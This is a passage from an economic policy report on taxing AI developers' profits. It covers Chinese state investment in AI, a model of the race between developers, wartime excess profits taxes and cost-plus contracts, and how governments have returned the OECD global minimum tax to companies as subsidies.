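*How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-affiliated investors supplied over 90% of the money committed to China's private-equity market in 2025, up from just under 79% in 2021. These figures cover all industries and exclude profits that large companies reinvest. Technology start-ups in China may therefore find it hard to avoid state money, even though private companies fund much of the country's frontier AI development.

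### Does the support work?

Supporters argue that state investors are more patient than private ones. The China Internet Investment Fund led a 600-million-yuan investment in the speech-recognition company Unisound in 2018 and waited seven years for it to list. Beraja and colleagues found that government funds chose companies with weaker records than private funds did, but that those companies later grew faster. Private investors also tended to follow the government funds. This suggests that officials sometimes find promising companies that private investors overlook, although the companies might have grown without government money.

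Critics expect state investment to produce overcapacity, and Chen raises the danger that this will "suffocate" the economy. Computing hubs are already an example. MIT Technology Review reported in March 2025 that many new data centres stood nearly empty, and cited Chinese press estimates that up to 80% of newly built computing capacity was unused. Local governments had built quickly, often in places or with equipment that did not suit customers' needs.

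A year later, developers were short of computing power. Zhipu says demand has exceeded supply since February 2026, and Caixin Global reports that Zhipu and MiniMax raised their prices in response. An idle data centre with old chips does little to relieve this shortage. Zhipu has cut its cost of running models on domestic chips by 80% since the start of 2026, but it says the main technical constraint is the chips' memory capacity and bandwidth.

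If developers cannot buy enough good chips, giving them more money mainly raises the price of the chips available. DeepSeek's doubled funding target suggests that leading Chinese developers can now find private money, so another state investment in DeepSeek would probably replace private investment without speeding up its research. Money for chip factories could do more in the long run because it addresses the shortage. State shareholdings mattered more for companies such as Zhipu in 2025, when they had large losses and no stock-market listing.

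### What an American tax would change in China

A profits tax on American developers would not change Chinese developers' tax rate, subsidies or home market. A tax on sales could affect some Chinese developers directly. MiniMax earns most of its revenue outside China, so a law that covered foreign companies' sales in the United States might apply to it. If the law exempted those sales, Chinese models would become slightly cheaper relative to American ones. A 3% tax like the one in the House bill would probably lead few customers to switch, since Zhipu raised its prices for online access by 83% in early 2026 and still could not meet demand.

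The main effect would come through the race itself. Suppose a Chinese developer spends x and its American rival spends y, and the Chinese developer's chance of winning is x/(x + y). If its effective prize is E, it does best by spending

x = √(Ey) − y

If E is $25 billion and American spending is $16 billion, the Chinese developer spends $4 billion and has a 20% chance of winning. If a tax cuts American spending to $9 billion, the Chinese developer spends $6 billion because the race is closer, and its chance of winning rises to 40%. Total spending still falls from $20 billion to $15 billion, because the Chinese increase offsets only $2 billion of the $7 billion American cut.

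The result depends on which developer is ahead. If the effective prize were $100 billion, the Chinese developer would spend $24 billion and its American rival $16 billion. If American spending then fell to $9 billion, the Chinese developer would cut its own to $21 billion because it would need less to stay ahead. The example assumes that the American developer does not respond again and that the same spending produces the same progress in both countries.

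Chinese developers currently spend much less than American ones. Zhipu spent $317 million on research in the first half of 2026, while Anthropic spent about 16 times as much on short-term compute alone in the following quarter. The example with a smaller Chinese developer is therefore more realistic, but a chip shortage could prevent the spending increase it predicts. Even if the developer could spend no more than $4 billion, its chance of winning would rise from 20% to 31%, only because its rival had slowed down.

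The Chinese government might also respond to a slower American industry, either by spending more to take the lead or by spending less. Its main programmes all began before the American tax bills of 2026, and the chip fund is a response to American export controls. Changes to those controls would probably affect Chinese development more than a tax on American profits would, because the controls determine how many advanced chips Chinese developers can buy.

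## Excess profits taxes and cost-plus contracts in the Second World War

Between 1940 and 1945 the United States taxed companies' excess profits at rates of up to 95% and paid many of the same companies to expand. Industrial output roughly doubled. People who expect public money to cancel out an AI profits tax can cite this as a precedent, but so can people who think an industry can grow under a very high tax. Which side the precedent supports depends on who paid for the factories, and on whether the government paid because of the tax or because of the war.

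### How the American tax worked

Congress passed the excess profits tax in October 1940, fourteen months before Pearl Harbor. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Excess Profits Tax Amendments of 1941* (1941), the tax was meant to help pay for rearmament and to stop rearmament from creating "new war millionaires". Many Americans remembered the profits companies had made in the First World War. *Taking a Nickel Out of the Cash Register*, by the historian Mark Wilson (2010), cites a Treasury study in which companies' after-tax income rose from $4.7 billion in 1913 to $8.0 billion in 1917.

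A company could calculate its normal, exempt profit in two ways. The first method exempted 95% of its average earnings from 1936 to 1939. If one of those years was unusually bad, the company could raise that year's earnings to 75% of the average of the other three. The second method exempted a fixed return on the company's capital. By the end of the war, the rate was 8% on the first $5 million, 6% on the next $5 million and 5% on the rest, and half of any borrowed money counted as capital. The company used whichever method exempted more profit, as the Joint Committee on Internal Revenue Taxation's *Summary of H. R. 9827* (1950) explains.

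The 1940 excess profits tax had graduated rates of up to 50%. Congress raised the top rate to 60% in 1941 and replaced the graduated rates with a flat 90% rate in 1942. The Revenue Act of 1943 raised the rate to 95%, according to the Tax Policy Center. But Time's *New Hope for Business* described three concessions in the 1942 law. The law capped income tax and excess profits tax together at 80% of a company's income. The government would refund 10% of the excess profits tax after the war. Companies could carry losses and unused exemptions back two years to reclaim tax they had already paid.

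Suppose a company earned an average of $10 million a year before the war, has $80 million of capital and makes $30 million in 1944. It can exempt $9.5 million from the excess profits tax based on its past earnings, but only $4.2 million based on its capital, so it uses its earnings. It pays the ordinary income tax, at 40%, only on the exempt profit.

| Tax bill for 1944 | $ million |
|---|---|
| Profit | 30.00 |
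| Exempt as normal profit | 9.50 |
| Fixed exemption for every company | 0.01 |
| Excess profit | 20.49 |
| Excess profits tax at 95% | 19.47 |
| Income tax at 40% on the other 9.51 | 3.80 |
| Total tax | 23.27 |
| Post-war refund | −1.95 |
| Tax after refund | 21.32 |

The company keeps about $8.7 million, or 29% of its profit. The 80% limit would be $24 million, so it does not apply. With a profit of $60 million, the two taxes would come to $51.8 million and the limit would reduce them to $48 million.

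Below the limit, the company in the example keeps 14.5 cents of each extra dollar of profit after the refund. Once its profit passes about $35 million and it reaches the limit, it keeps 28 cents. The limit therefore gave companies with the largest wartime gains more reason to increase their profits than companies with moderate gains.

The carryback protected companies against a post-war slump. Suppose the same company makes only $3.5 million in 1946, which is $6 million less than its normal profit. It can add the unused $6 million to its exemption for 1944, so that $6 million of its 1944 income is taxed at 40% instead of 95%. The company gets back $3.3 million, but its post-war refund shrinks by $0.57 million, so it gains $2.73 million overall. The carryback of losses worked similarly and supplied some of the loss relief that keeps a profits tax from discouraging risky investment, but it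 did not help a new company that had never paid the tax.

New and fast-growing companies also fared badly under the earnings method, because they had little past profit to exempt. The Tax Foundation quotes a complaint that the First World War tax "discourages new ventures and confirms old ventures in their monopolies". Growing companies had to find cash for wages and materials as well as for their tax bills.

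### Write-offs and government factories

A manufacturer in 1940 had to consider what a war plant would be worth after the war. Time's *War Front State of Rearmament* gave the example of Packard, a carmaker that might spend $30 million on equipment to build Rolls-Royce aircraft engines and then find no peacetime market for them. Under ordinary tax rules, Packard would have had to deduct the cost gradually over the equipment's physical life, which would continue long after the high profits had ended.

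The law that created the excess profits tax let companies write off defence plants over five years if the Army or Navy and a civilian defence commission certified the plants as necessary. If the emergency ended sooner, the owner could take all the deductions over the shorter period.

Suppose a company spends $10 million on a plant that would normally last 20 years, and its tax rate is 85.5% after the refund for five years and 40% after that. The certified write-off saves it $8.55 million in tax over the five years. On the ordinary schedule, it would deduct only a quarter of the cost while the high rate applied, and its total saving would be about $5.14 million. The certificate is therefore worth $3.4 million, a third of the plant's price, even without counting the benefit of getting the money sooner. Full expensing today gains a server buyer 2.6% at the 21% rate. The wartime relief was worth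 far more because it moved deductions into years with a much higher tax rate.

Officials tried to prevent companies from collecting twice for the same plant. If the government was already repaying the cost of a plant through the price of the weapons, the company could take the tax write-off only with a certificate that the contract protected the government's interest in the plant. *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities* (Allen 1944), an official history for the War Production Board, describes how the paperwork piled up alarmingly. Congress repealed the requirement in February 1942.

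Under another form of contract, the company built the plant with its own or borrowed money and the government repaid the whole cost in five yearly instalments. The company could then buy the plant at a fair value or hand it over to the government.

The government usually paid for the largest projects from the start. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender dating from the Depression, could lend to defence manufacturers or buy their shares from 1940, according to *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation* by its chairman, Charles Henderson. Its subsidiary, the Defense Plant Corporation, built factories and leased them to companies, often for a token rent and with an option to buy. The government owned the factories, so the companies risked almost none of their own capital.

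John Snyder, an executive at the Defense Plant Corporation, recalled in an interview quoted by American Affairs that the corporation had advanced more than $11 billion. Jesse Jones, who ran the federal lending agencies, put the figure at more than $9 billion. Jones also said that by the end of the war, the corporation's investment accounted for 96% of the country's synthetic rubber capacity, 90% of its magnesium capacity and 71% of its capacity for making aircraft and their engines.

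### Cost-plus contracts

The armed forces also paid for much of the work while it was under way. A 1940 law allowed the Army to pay up to 30% of a contract's price in advance and to use cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, with a fee of up to 7% of the estimated cost. Such contracts suited new weapons, because nobody knew what a bomber would cost before a factory had built some.

Congress outlawed contracts that paid a fee as a percentage of actual costs, which had produced large profits in the First World War, according to *Acquisition in World War II*. Suppose both sides expect an order to cost $100 million and agree on a 7% fee. If the cost rises to $120 million, a supplier with a fixed fee still receives $7 million, but one paid a percentage of actual costs receives $8.4 million and so profits from waste.

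A fixed fee removes the reward for overspending but does not reward saving. If the supplier cuts the cost from $100 million to $90 million, the government keeps the whole $10 million. The legal limit on the fee applied before tax. In 1941 the manager of Beech Aircraft complained about a bill to limit all war profits to 7% of costs. Wilson calculates that this would have left about 1.5% after tax.

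### How officials took back profits

Prices set in a hurry gave some suppliers far more profit than expected. In April 1942, Congress introduced renegotiation instead of imposing one profit limit on every contract. Officials reviewed a company's war business over a whole year and decided how much of its profit was excessive. They could demand a refund, lower the price of future deliveries or both. If the company did not agree, they could set the amount themselves. They could let an efficient supplier keep more than a wasteful one, which a tax at a single rate cannot do.

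In the year to May 1943, the War Department reviewed $18.5 billion of contracts held by 1,658 companies. According to Time, the department found excess profits at two thirds of the companies and recovered $1.866 billion, about 10% of the contracts' value. Almost two thirds of this came from lower prices on future deliveries. Over the whole war, renegotiation reduced the average pre-tax profit of the companies it affected from 18.5% to 10.8% of sales, according to figures that Wilson cites.

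Much of the money recovered through renegotiation would have gone to the government in tax anyway. Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, had to refund $3.25 million of its 1942 profit, but this cost it only about $600,000 after tax. If tax would have taken four fifths of the $1.866 billion the War Department recovered, renegotiation gained the government about $370 million extra. Renegotiation also lowered prices before companies collected the money.

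James Lincoln, the company's owner, fought the refund in court. Others accepted the principle but disliked the amounts. *Renegotiation of the Aircraft Industry*, from the aircraft makers' trade group, the Aerospace Industries Association, said that taxes and renegotiation had left the industry in a "precarious financial condition" just as orders were about to fall. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld renegotiation in 1948. Even the Tax Foundation, which opposed a new excess profits tax for the Korean War, recommended renegotiation as a more direct way to recover profits from defence work.

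### Did companies hold back in 1940?

In the summer of 1940 the slow pace of rearmament alarmed officials. In June Congress provided $400 million for 4,000 aircraft, but seven weeks later the Secretary of War testified that the Army had signed contracts for only 33. Newspapers and politicians argued over whether companies were refusing to invest until they got the tax terms they wanted.

Much of the evidence for this comes from officials who were trying to get the factories built. The defence commission first considered a fast write-off on 3 July. Three weeks later one of its members, Edward Stettinius, reported that manufacturers of light armour plate "will not begin operations until the question of the rate of amortization" was settled. According to Allen, the commissioners agreed that uncertainty and delay were seriously hampering expansion.

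President Roosevelt added to the delay by tying the write-off to the excess profits tax. The commission wanted Congress to pass the write-off first, since companies wanted it and few legislators objected. Roosevelt announced on 10 July that the two should pass together, and the combined law did not take effect until 8 October. It covered plants begun after 10 June, so companies that started building after that date without waiting for the law still got the write-off, but they could not have counted on this in July.

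Taxes were only one reason for caution. Allen also lists the coming presidential election, new forms of contract, doubts about how long the emergency would last, and slow decisions at the top of government. A survey by the business magazine Fortune in October 1940, the month the law passed, found that 77% of executives had reservations about rearmament work. The Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian group, sees this as part of a wider reluctance to deal with Roosevelt's administration.

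There was no shortage of money either. In the autumn the Federal Reserve reported from a survey that financial institutions were willing to lend about $3 billion for defence plants. William Knudsen, the commissioner in charge of production, said this was several times what was then thought necessary. The survey did not measure whether manufacturers were willing to borrow.

Total private investment rose by a third between 1940 and 1941, from $13.6 billion to $18.1 billion. This fits the view that companies had been waiting for the law, but the economy was also recovering and military orders were growing. Robert Higgs, an economic historian critical of wartime controls, argues in FEE's *When the Government Took Over U.S. Investment* (2006) that companies remained reluctant to invest in the most urgent projects despite the concessions, so the government paid for most of them.

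Unsettled tax terms probably delayed some plants by weeks or months, but settling them did not produce enough private investment. Companies demanding better terms and companies that feared being left with a useless factory would both have waited, and it is unclear from the record how many there were of each.

### Who paid and who profited

When rearmament began, officials expected private investors to finance most of the new factories. Instead, the government invested $17.2 billion in industry during the war, equal to about a sixth of the country's output in 1940. Companies invested roughly $9 billion in war plants, much of it with the help of certified write-offs.

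| US$ billion | 1940 | 1943 |
|---|---|---|
| Gross private investment | 13.6 | 6.1 |
| Gross government investment | 4.4 | 39.1 |
| Corporate profits before tax | about 10 | about 25 |
| Corporate profits after tax | about 7 | about 11 |

Government investment in the table includes ships, tanks and aircraft as well as factories. Private investment fell mainly because officials diverted steel, machinery and labour to the war, so the fall does not measure the effect of the tax.

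Taxes took nearly three quarters of the increase in profits between 1940 and 1943. After-tax profits still rose by more than half, while prices rose by about a quarter. The Federal Reserve's index of industrial production more than doubled, from 114 in the spring of 1940 to 247 in late 1943, but the index relied partly on hours worked, and other measures show less growth. Factories built about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944. American industry produced nearly two thirds of the munitions the Allies used, according to UNC Charlotte's *Historian’s Book Offers Fresh Look at Business Role in World War II* (2017).

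Companies using government factories could earn high returns on their own capital despite low margins. Suppose a company has $100 million of war sales and only $10 million of its own capital, because the government owns the plant. At the average margin after renegotiation, it makes $10.8 million before tax. Under the 1944 rules, the 80% limit applies, and after the refund the company keeps about $3 million, which is 3% of its sales but 30% of its capital.

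The UNC Charlotte article, about a later book by Wilson, describes how business leaders advertised their part in the war effort and dismissed the public sector's. The investment figures show how much of the public contribution they left out. But most of the factories had little value after the war. The FEE article cites a 1946 Federal Reserve study that reported a prevailing view that about two thirds of government-owned war plants could not be adapted to peacetime production. Few of the emergency shipyards sold for as much as 12% of their cost. Private investors had good reason to avoid such projects whatever the tax rate.

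### Britain's 100% rate

Britain introduced an excess profits tax of 60% in 1939 and raised it to 100% in 1940. The higher rate removed the financial reward for efficiency once a company had reached its normal profit. The company kept none of the money it saved beyond that point, and it could spend more on advertising, repairs or extra staff without reducing its after-tax profit, as long as it could deduct the cost.

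The British government accepted that this was a problem and in 1941 promised to return 20% of the tax after the war, so companies could again expect to keep some of their excess profits. They would owe income tax on the refund and had to wait for it, so it was less generous than it looks beside the 14.5 cents on the dollar that American companies kept below the overall limit.

British factories still increased aircraft output from about 15,000 in 1940 to more than 26,000 in 1944. The government was directing labour and materials to them and paying for much of the new capacity, and many managers and workers cared more about winning the war than about profit. The high output therefore does not show that the 100% rate did no harm to efficiency, and nobody can observe what the same factories would have produced, or at what cost, under a lower rate.

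### What carries over to AI

The American government kept war production growing under a 95% excess profits tax by paying for most of the factories and most of their output. In the model of a developer's spending, this raised the public share of costs, s, to nearly 1 for a company with a leased factory and a cost-plus contract, so the company needed little private profit to justify expanding.

Most of this backing was a response to the war rather than the tax. Without an excess profits tax, the armed forces would still have needed aircraft, and private investors would still have doubted the long-term value of bomber plants. The write-off was closer to a strict offset, since Roosevelt insisted on passing it with the tax. But manufacturers wanted it mainly because their plants might become useless, and they would have wanted it under the ordinary income tax too.

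A government today would find it much harder to influence AI developers' profits through contracts than it was to influence arms manufacturers' profits in the Second World War. The wartime state was almost the only customer for weapons. It set or revised prices, rationed materials and stopped the production of civilian cars, so manufacturers had few other uses for their factories. Frontier developers such as Anthropic earn most of their revenue from private customers, so neither renegotiation nor generous prices on Pentagon contracts would change their profits much.

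The wartime conditions on public money are easier for governments to copy. During the war, the government kept ownership of the factories it paid for, tried to stop companies from collecting twice for the same plant, and took back part of their profits. A government that guaranteed loans for data centres could likewise keep a claim on the buildings or on unexpected profits. Its support would then restore less of the incentive removed by a tax than the headline value of that support implies.

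The wartime method of setting normal profit would favour established companies over specialist laboratories. If 2025 were the base period, Alphabet could exempt about $137 billion a year, or 95% of its American profit in 2025. Anthropic has no past profits, so it would have to base its exemption on its capital. The wartime scale would exempt about 5% of what it had raised by October 2026, or roughly $7 billion a year. If Anthropic kept earning adjusted operating profit at the third quarter's rate, about $2.9 billion a year would be taxed at 95%.

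A high tax that developers expect to be temporary could speed up AI development. Suppose a developer's profits are taxed at 85.5%, it expects the tax to end in a few years, and it can deduct research spending immediately. A $100 million research project then costs it only $14.5 million after tax. If the project earns its income after the rate has returned to 21%, it needs to bring in only about $18 million to break even, ignoring the delay in receiving it. Wartime manufacturers had the same incentive but could not easily act on it, because officials controlled steel, machine tools and labour. An AI developer would have a strong incentive to spend more on research and compute while the high rate lasted, limited only by the supply of chips and electricity.

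## Governments that return a profit tax as a subsidy: the global minimum tax

Since 2024, dozens of governments have begun charging large multinational companies a minimum tax of 15% on their profits. Many of these governments had attracted the companies with low taxes and feared losing them. Their behaviour since then is evidence of how readily governments return a profit tax to the companies that pay it.

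### How the top-up works

More than 135 countries and territories agreed on the plan in October 2021 through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. It covers corporate groups with annual revenue above €750 million, which Anthropic and OpenAI have both passed. A corporate group that pays less than 15% tax on its profit in any one country owes a top-up on that profit, after deducting an allowance based on its payroll and physical assets there. In 2026 the allowance is 9.4% of payroll and 7.4% of physical assets, so a data centre worth $10 billion exempts $740 million of profit from the top-up that year.

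The country where the group earns the profit can collect the top-up through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the parent company's home country may collect it. If neither does, other countries where the group operates may. A low-tax country that declines the revenue may therefore just be giving it to another government.

*Impact of the Global Minimum Tax on Domestic Tax Legislation* (Koch, Ostermann and Spengel, 2026) found that 62 of 218 tax systems had a domestic top-up tax by 2026, up from 35 two years earlier. Countries were more likely to adopt one if the home countries of their main foreign investors would otherwise have collected the money. But 155 systems, including those of the United States and China, had adopted no part of the global minimum tax.

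### Why the form of support matters

The rules calculate a group's tax rate in a country by dividing its tax there by its profit there. An ordinary tax credit lowers this rate much more than a cash grant does, because the credit reduces the tax while the grant adds to the profit. The government pays out a refundable credit in cash if the company owes too little tax to use it. Because the company gets the money either way, the rules treat the credit as a grant, as Tax Notes (2023) explains. For this treatment, British law, in *Multinational top-up tax*, requires that the company be entitled to the money within four years.

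Suppose a company makes a profit of 100, owes 15 in tax, and receives government support worth 10. The table leaves out the allowance for real activity and any special relief.

| | No support | Refundable credit of 10 | Non-refundable credit of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit under the rules | 100 | 110 | 100 |
| Tax under the rules | 15 | 15 | 5 |
| Computed rate | 15% | 13.6% | 5% |
| Top-up | 0 | 1.5 | 10 |
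| Company keeps | 85 | 93.5 | 85 |

The top-up takes back the whole of the non-refundable credit but only 15% of the refundable one. A cash grant of 10 has the same result as the refundable credit. For companies with a very large allowance, however, the extra income from a refundable credit can create a top-up that a non-refundable one would not (*When is a qualifying refundable tax credit not beneficial*).

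Before the minimum tax, the company with the non-refundable credit would have kept 95. The tax costs it 10, and a government that makes the credit refundable gives back 8.5 of that. So a country can return most of the tax by changing the form of its incentives, without spending more on them.

### The agreement of January 2026

The United States objected to other countries taxing American companies under these rules. In January 2026 the countries in the scheme agreed to exempt groups with an American parent from top-ups collected by any country other than the one where they earn the profit. Mayer Brown's *OECD Pillar Two side by side system and new safe harbors* (2026) traces the exemption to a June 2025 political deal among the G7 countries, made on the grounds that American law already taxes these groups robustly. Domestic top-up taxes still apply, so Google would still owe an Irish top-up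 on low-taxed profit in Ireland, but no foreign government can now collect one on its profit in the United States.

Without the exemption, if the United States had given a developer an ordinary research credit, other countries could have collected its value as a top-up tax. Congress can now return a tax to American developers through ordinary credits without that risk.

The same agreement also protected some incentives from the top-up tax for companies from every country. Under the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026), a company may count certain incentives as tax paid. They must be generally available and depend on spending or on the quantity of physical goods produced. Grants and deals that depend on official discretion do not qualify. In the example, the non-refundable credit would bring the tax back up to 15 in the calculation, so the company would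 owe no top-up and keep the full 10.

This relief cannot exceed 5.5% of payroll or of yearly depreciation on physical assets, whichever is greater. Companies can instead choose a cap of 1% of the assets' recorded value. A group that depreciates $10 billion of new servers evenly over five years has $2 billion of depreciation a year, so up to $110 million of credits a year could count as tax paid. Immediate write-offs don't need this relief, because the rules already adjust for deductions that only change the timing of tax.

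Bloomberg Tax's *New OECD Rules Impact Tax Incentive Design for Global Businesses* (2026) calls the change a substantial policy shift that gives countries more flexibility. The change applies to financial years from 2026. The OECD added the January guidance to its official commentary on 28 May, according to RegFollower. The countries in the scheme must finish reviewing the whole arrangement by 2029.

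### What governments did with the money

Vietnam linked the tax to a subsidy most directly. When its parliament approved a top-up tax in November 2023, it also backed an investor support fund that would draw on the revenue. The government set up this Investment Support Fund by decree at the end of 2024. It pays cash towards research, training, equipment and high-tech production, and can cover up to half the initial cost of a research centre for chips or AI.

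Bermuda had no corporate income tax until 2025, when it introduced a 15% tax that applies only to groups above the €750 million threshold. Koch and colleagues report that the government announced tax credits alongside the tax to keep the island attractive, mainly to insurers. Only companies that owe the new tax need compensation for it, so this support is hard to explain without the tax.

The United Arab Emirates' finance ministry announced a domestic top-up tax and a research credit in December 2024. The tax took effect the following month. The planned credit was 30% to 50% of research spending and might be refundable. A research credit regime was in place by April 2026, and *The UAE R&D tax credit* (Reddy, 2026) advises multinationals on how it interacts with the minimum tax. The timing suggests that the tax and the credit are linked, but the UAE also wants research for its own sake, as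 its spending on AI shows.

Singapore is harder to classify because it had offered investors reduced rates and allowances for decades before the minimum tax. Its 2024 budget confirmed its top-up tax and announced a Refundable Investment Credit worth up to 50% of qualifying costs. The minimum tax explains why the new credit is refundable, but much of the support would probably have existed anyway. Koch and colleagues list Barbados, Belgium, Brazil, Hungary, Israel and the Netherlands among other countries that introduced or redesigned credits to suit the rules. Berita Pajak's *QRTC in GloBE rules shifts international tax competition* reports that Thailand and Vietnam are preparing refundable credits too.

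Ireland raised its refundable research credit to offset the minimum tax. The credit was 25% of spending, so a company that spent €100 million on research received €25 million. Under the minimum tax, that company owes up to €3.75 million more in top-up tax and keeps at least €21.25 million. From 2024 the government raised the credit to 30%, which leaves the company at least €25.5 million after the top-up. The finance minister said the increase would preserve the credit's net value for companies subject to the minimum tax. The government raised the credit again for 2026, to 35%, which was more than it needed to offset the tax on the credit.

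The share of the minimum tax that the credit returns depends on how much research a company does relative to its profit. Both companies below spend €100 million on research in Ireland, where the ordinary tax rate is 12.5%. The first column shows a company with large profits from earlier work, and the second shows one that spends as much on research as it earns. Profit is after research costs but before the credit, and a minus sign means the state pays the company.

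| Net tax, € million | Profit of 1,000 | Profit of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum tax, 25% credit | 100.00 | −12.50 |
| Minimum tax, 25% credit | 128.75 | −6.25 |
| Minimum tax, 35% credit | 120.25 | −14.75 |

The larger credit returns about 30% of what the minimum tax costs the very profitable company, and it leaves the research-heavy company better off than before the tax. A frontier developer is more like the research-heavy company, since it spends heavily on research relative to its profits. If a government returned an AI profits tax as a research credit, the money would flow towards the developers that were expanding fastest.

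Such a credit could also be large enough to cancel a much higher tax. In the model of a developer's spending without deductions, a government had to pay about 29% of costs to offset a rise in the tax rate from 21% to 50%. Ireland already pays about that much for research, since its credit is worth 29.75% of research spending after the minimum tax takes its 15%. However, the credit does not cover everything a developer buys, and an AI profits tax could count it as income.

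### How much of the tax survived

Governments have kept much of the money. The Irish Times (2026) reports in *OECD ‘top-up’ corporate tax to deliver €5bn boost to exchequer next year* that Ireland's deputy prime minister expects the top-up to raise €5 billion next year and €3 billion a year in the longer term. Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda also expect large gains. *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?* (Speck, 2026) quotes Guernsey's treasury chief telling the Financial Times that fewer than 10% of multinationals were relocating because of the tax. If most companies stay without compensation, a government has little reason to pay it.

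Company accounts also provide some evidence. *MNE responses to the global minimum tax* compares multinationals just above the €750 million threshold with those just below it, before and after the tax began. The OECD (2026) reported that in the first year, tax rates rose for companies above the threshold relative to those below it. It found no statistically significant fall in investment or employment at the companies above the threshold.

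This evidence against an offset is weaker than it looks. In the worked example, a company that receives a grant of 10 still has a tax rate of 13.6%, close to the 15% it would have without the grant. Tax rates can therefore rise while governments return much of the tax in cash. Steady investment is consistent with an offset, but also with a tax that fell mainly on economic rent. And the first year was 2024, before the Emirati and Singaporean taxes began.

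To stop governments from returning the tax, the rules already forbid "related benefits", which Alvarez & Marsal (2026), a consulting firm, describes as incentives limited to the groups that owe the minimum tax or otherwise meant to neutralise it. A country that offers them can lose recognition for its top-up tax, which lets other governments collect a top-up on the same profit. But it is hard to prove that an incentive is meant to neutralise the tax. Ireland's minister cited the tax in setting the rate of the country's larger research credit, but the credit was also open to small companies, so it was not limited to groups that owe the tax. In January 2026 the OECD was still working on guidance about which benefits count.

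### Making an AI profits tax harder to return

Legislators could count subsidies as part of the profit that an AI tax covers. At a 50% rate, a government would then have to pay twice what it wanted a developer to keep, as with taxed contract profits. This would deter foreign governments and American states, because half of their money would go to the federal treasury, but it would hardly deter the federal government, which would get half of its own money back as tax. Cheap loans and priority access to chips are also difficult to value, and a developer with large losses would owe no tax on its subsidies.

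Windfall Trust, a nonprofit that works on the economic effects of AI, suggests a similar tax in *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI*, which would raise the global minimum rate for the most profitable companies. At a 50% minimum, the company in the worked example would keep 5 of its refundable credit instead of 8.5. Because the tax would apply to all very profitable companies, it would not require a definition of AI, which is a difficulty for other proposals. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, an economist who doubts that AI needs new taxes, says of token taxes in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026) that "if you can’t identify the base of a tax, you’re in trouble". But the existing minimum tax now exempts American groups' domestic profits from foreign top-ups, so a higher rate would not reach most of the profits of American developers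 unless Congress agreed to apply it.

A government could instead take back support from developers that later earn excess profits, much as wartime officials renegotiated contractors' profits. Suppose a developer has received $2 billion in grants and the government reclaims half of any excess profit, up to the amount of the grants. If the developer earns $3 billion in excess profit, it repays $1.5 billion. The main weakness is that the developer has the money while it is racing and repays it only if it succeeds, so the grant still speeds up its work if it is short of money.

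Officials can also waive repayment. The CHIPS Act programme required companies with large grants to share unexpectedly high cash flows with the government. When the government took a stake in Intel in 2025, it dropped the profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion it had already paid the company.

Publishing all the support each firm receives would make an offset easier to detect. The European Union requires its members to publish most individual subsidies above €100,000. A comparable American register would have to combine tax credits, loans, state exemptions and contracts, and show the date and purpose of each. Legislators could then see whether support rose after a tax took effect. But publication would not by itself prevent an offset, and governments would keep secret contracts off the register. Companies could also use the figures to demand the same support as their rivals.

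The EU has stronger powers over support from abroad. Under its Foreign Subsidies Regulation, in force since 2023, the European Commission can investigate companies that operate in the EU and receive subsidies from non-EU governments. It can order repayment, impose conditions or block a takeover. In 2024 it let e&, a telecoms company controlled by the UAE, buy a European rival's businesses only after e& gave up an unlimited state guarantee. Unlike most trade rules on subsidies, the regulation covers services, so it could apply to AI models. But the Commission must show that a subsidy distorts competition within the EU. A developer that used American or Gulf subsidies to train models elsewhere could accept conditions on its European business and continue its research as before.

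World Trade Organization (WTO) rules cover more countries but fewer subsidies. They ban subsidies that depend on exports or on the use of domestic goods. China's electricity discounts for data centres that use Chinese chips appear to fall under the ban on domestic-goods subsidies. Members can also challenge subsidies that favour particular companies or industries and harm another member's trade. These rules apply to goods such as chips and servers. Access to an AI model over the internet is generally a service, and WTO members have agreed only to negotiate limits on subsidies for services. Enforcement is also weak. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since 2019, so a government that loses can block a ruling by appealing.

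Governments could also claim that the subsidies protect national security. The WTO's agreement on goods lets members take action they consider necessary to protect their essential security interests, in matters that include military supply and international emergencies. Lawyers disagree about whether this exception extends to the subsidies agreement. In a 2019 dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a WTO panel ruled that panels may review whether the conditions for using the exception exist, but the United States maintains that each government decides this for itself. The White House has already compared its AI science programme to the Manhattan Project, so it could easily present support for frontier developers as a security measure.

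## Whether taxing private profits moves development to state-backed developers

If a tax reduced private AI development, state-backed development could grow in its place in three ways, each of which would leave different evidence. A taxed company could rely more on government money, a public project could replace private ones in the same country, or developers abroad could take the lead.

If a company came to rely more on the state after the tax took effect, a growing share of its revenue or financing would come from government. A new public project would need money from Congress, and it would hire researchers and buy chips that private laboratories had given up. If the lead moved abroad, foreign laboratories would close the gap faster than before, or American ones would expand in countries without the tax. A move abroad would be displacement in the strict sense only if the foreign developers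 were state-backed. DeepSeek, for example, got most of its money in mid-2026 from its founder and private companies.

No country has yet put a high tax on AI profits, so the evidence has to come from other industries and earlier periods.

### Does public research money replace private research?

Public money can crowd out private research when it pays for scientists whom companies would have employed, or for work that companies would have done anyway. It can also increase private research, for example when it pays for scientists' training or for basic research that companies then build on.

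Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, tested which effect is stronger. They related private research spending to earlier government funding, first across industries in the rich countries of the OECD and then across firms in France. Governments often fund industries that are already growing, which would distort a simple comparison. The economists therefore used changes in defence research budgets, which depend more on wars and politics than on companies' plans.

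Suppose aerospace usually receives 40% of a country's defence research money and the defence research budget rises by $10 billion. The predicted increase for aerospace is $4 billion, whatever aerospace companies were planning. If private research then rises more in aerospace than in industries that receive little of the money, the public money probably caused the difference.

"The Intellectual Spoils of War?" found that a 10% increase in government-funded research raised privately funded research in the same industry or firm by about 5%. In an industry with $10 billion of public and $20 billion of private research, an extra $1 billion from the government would lead companies to spend about $1 billion more. The percentage does not apply directly to frontier AI, where public research funding is tiny compared with private budgets.

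The effect in American states is in the same direction but weaker. ITIF's *Fact of the Week* (2021) summarises a study of 1968 to 2017 in which a 1% increase in military research funding raised private research by 0.11% to 0.14%.

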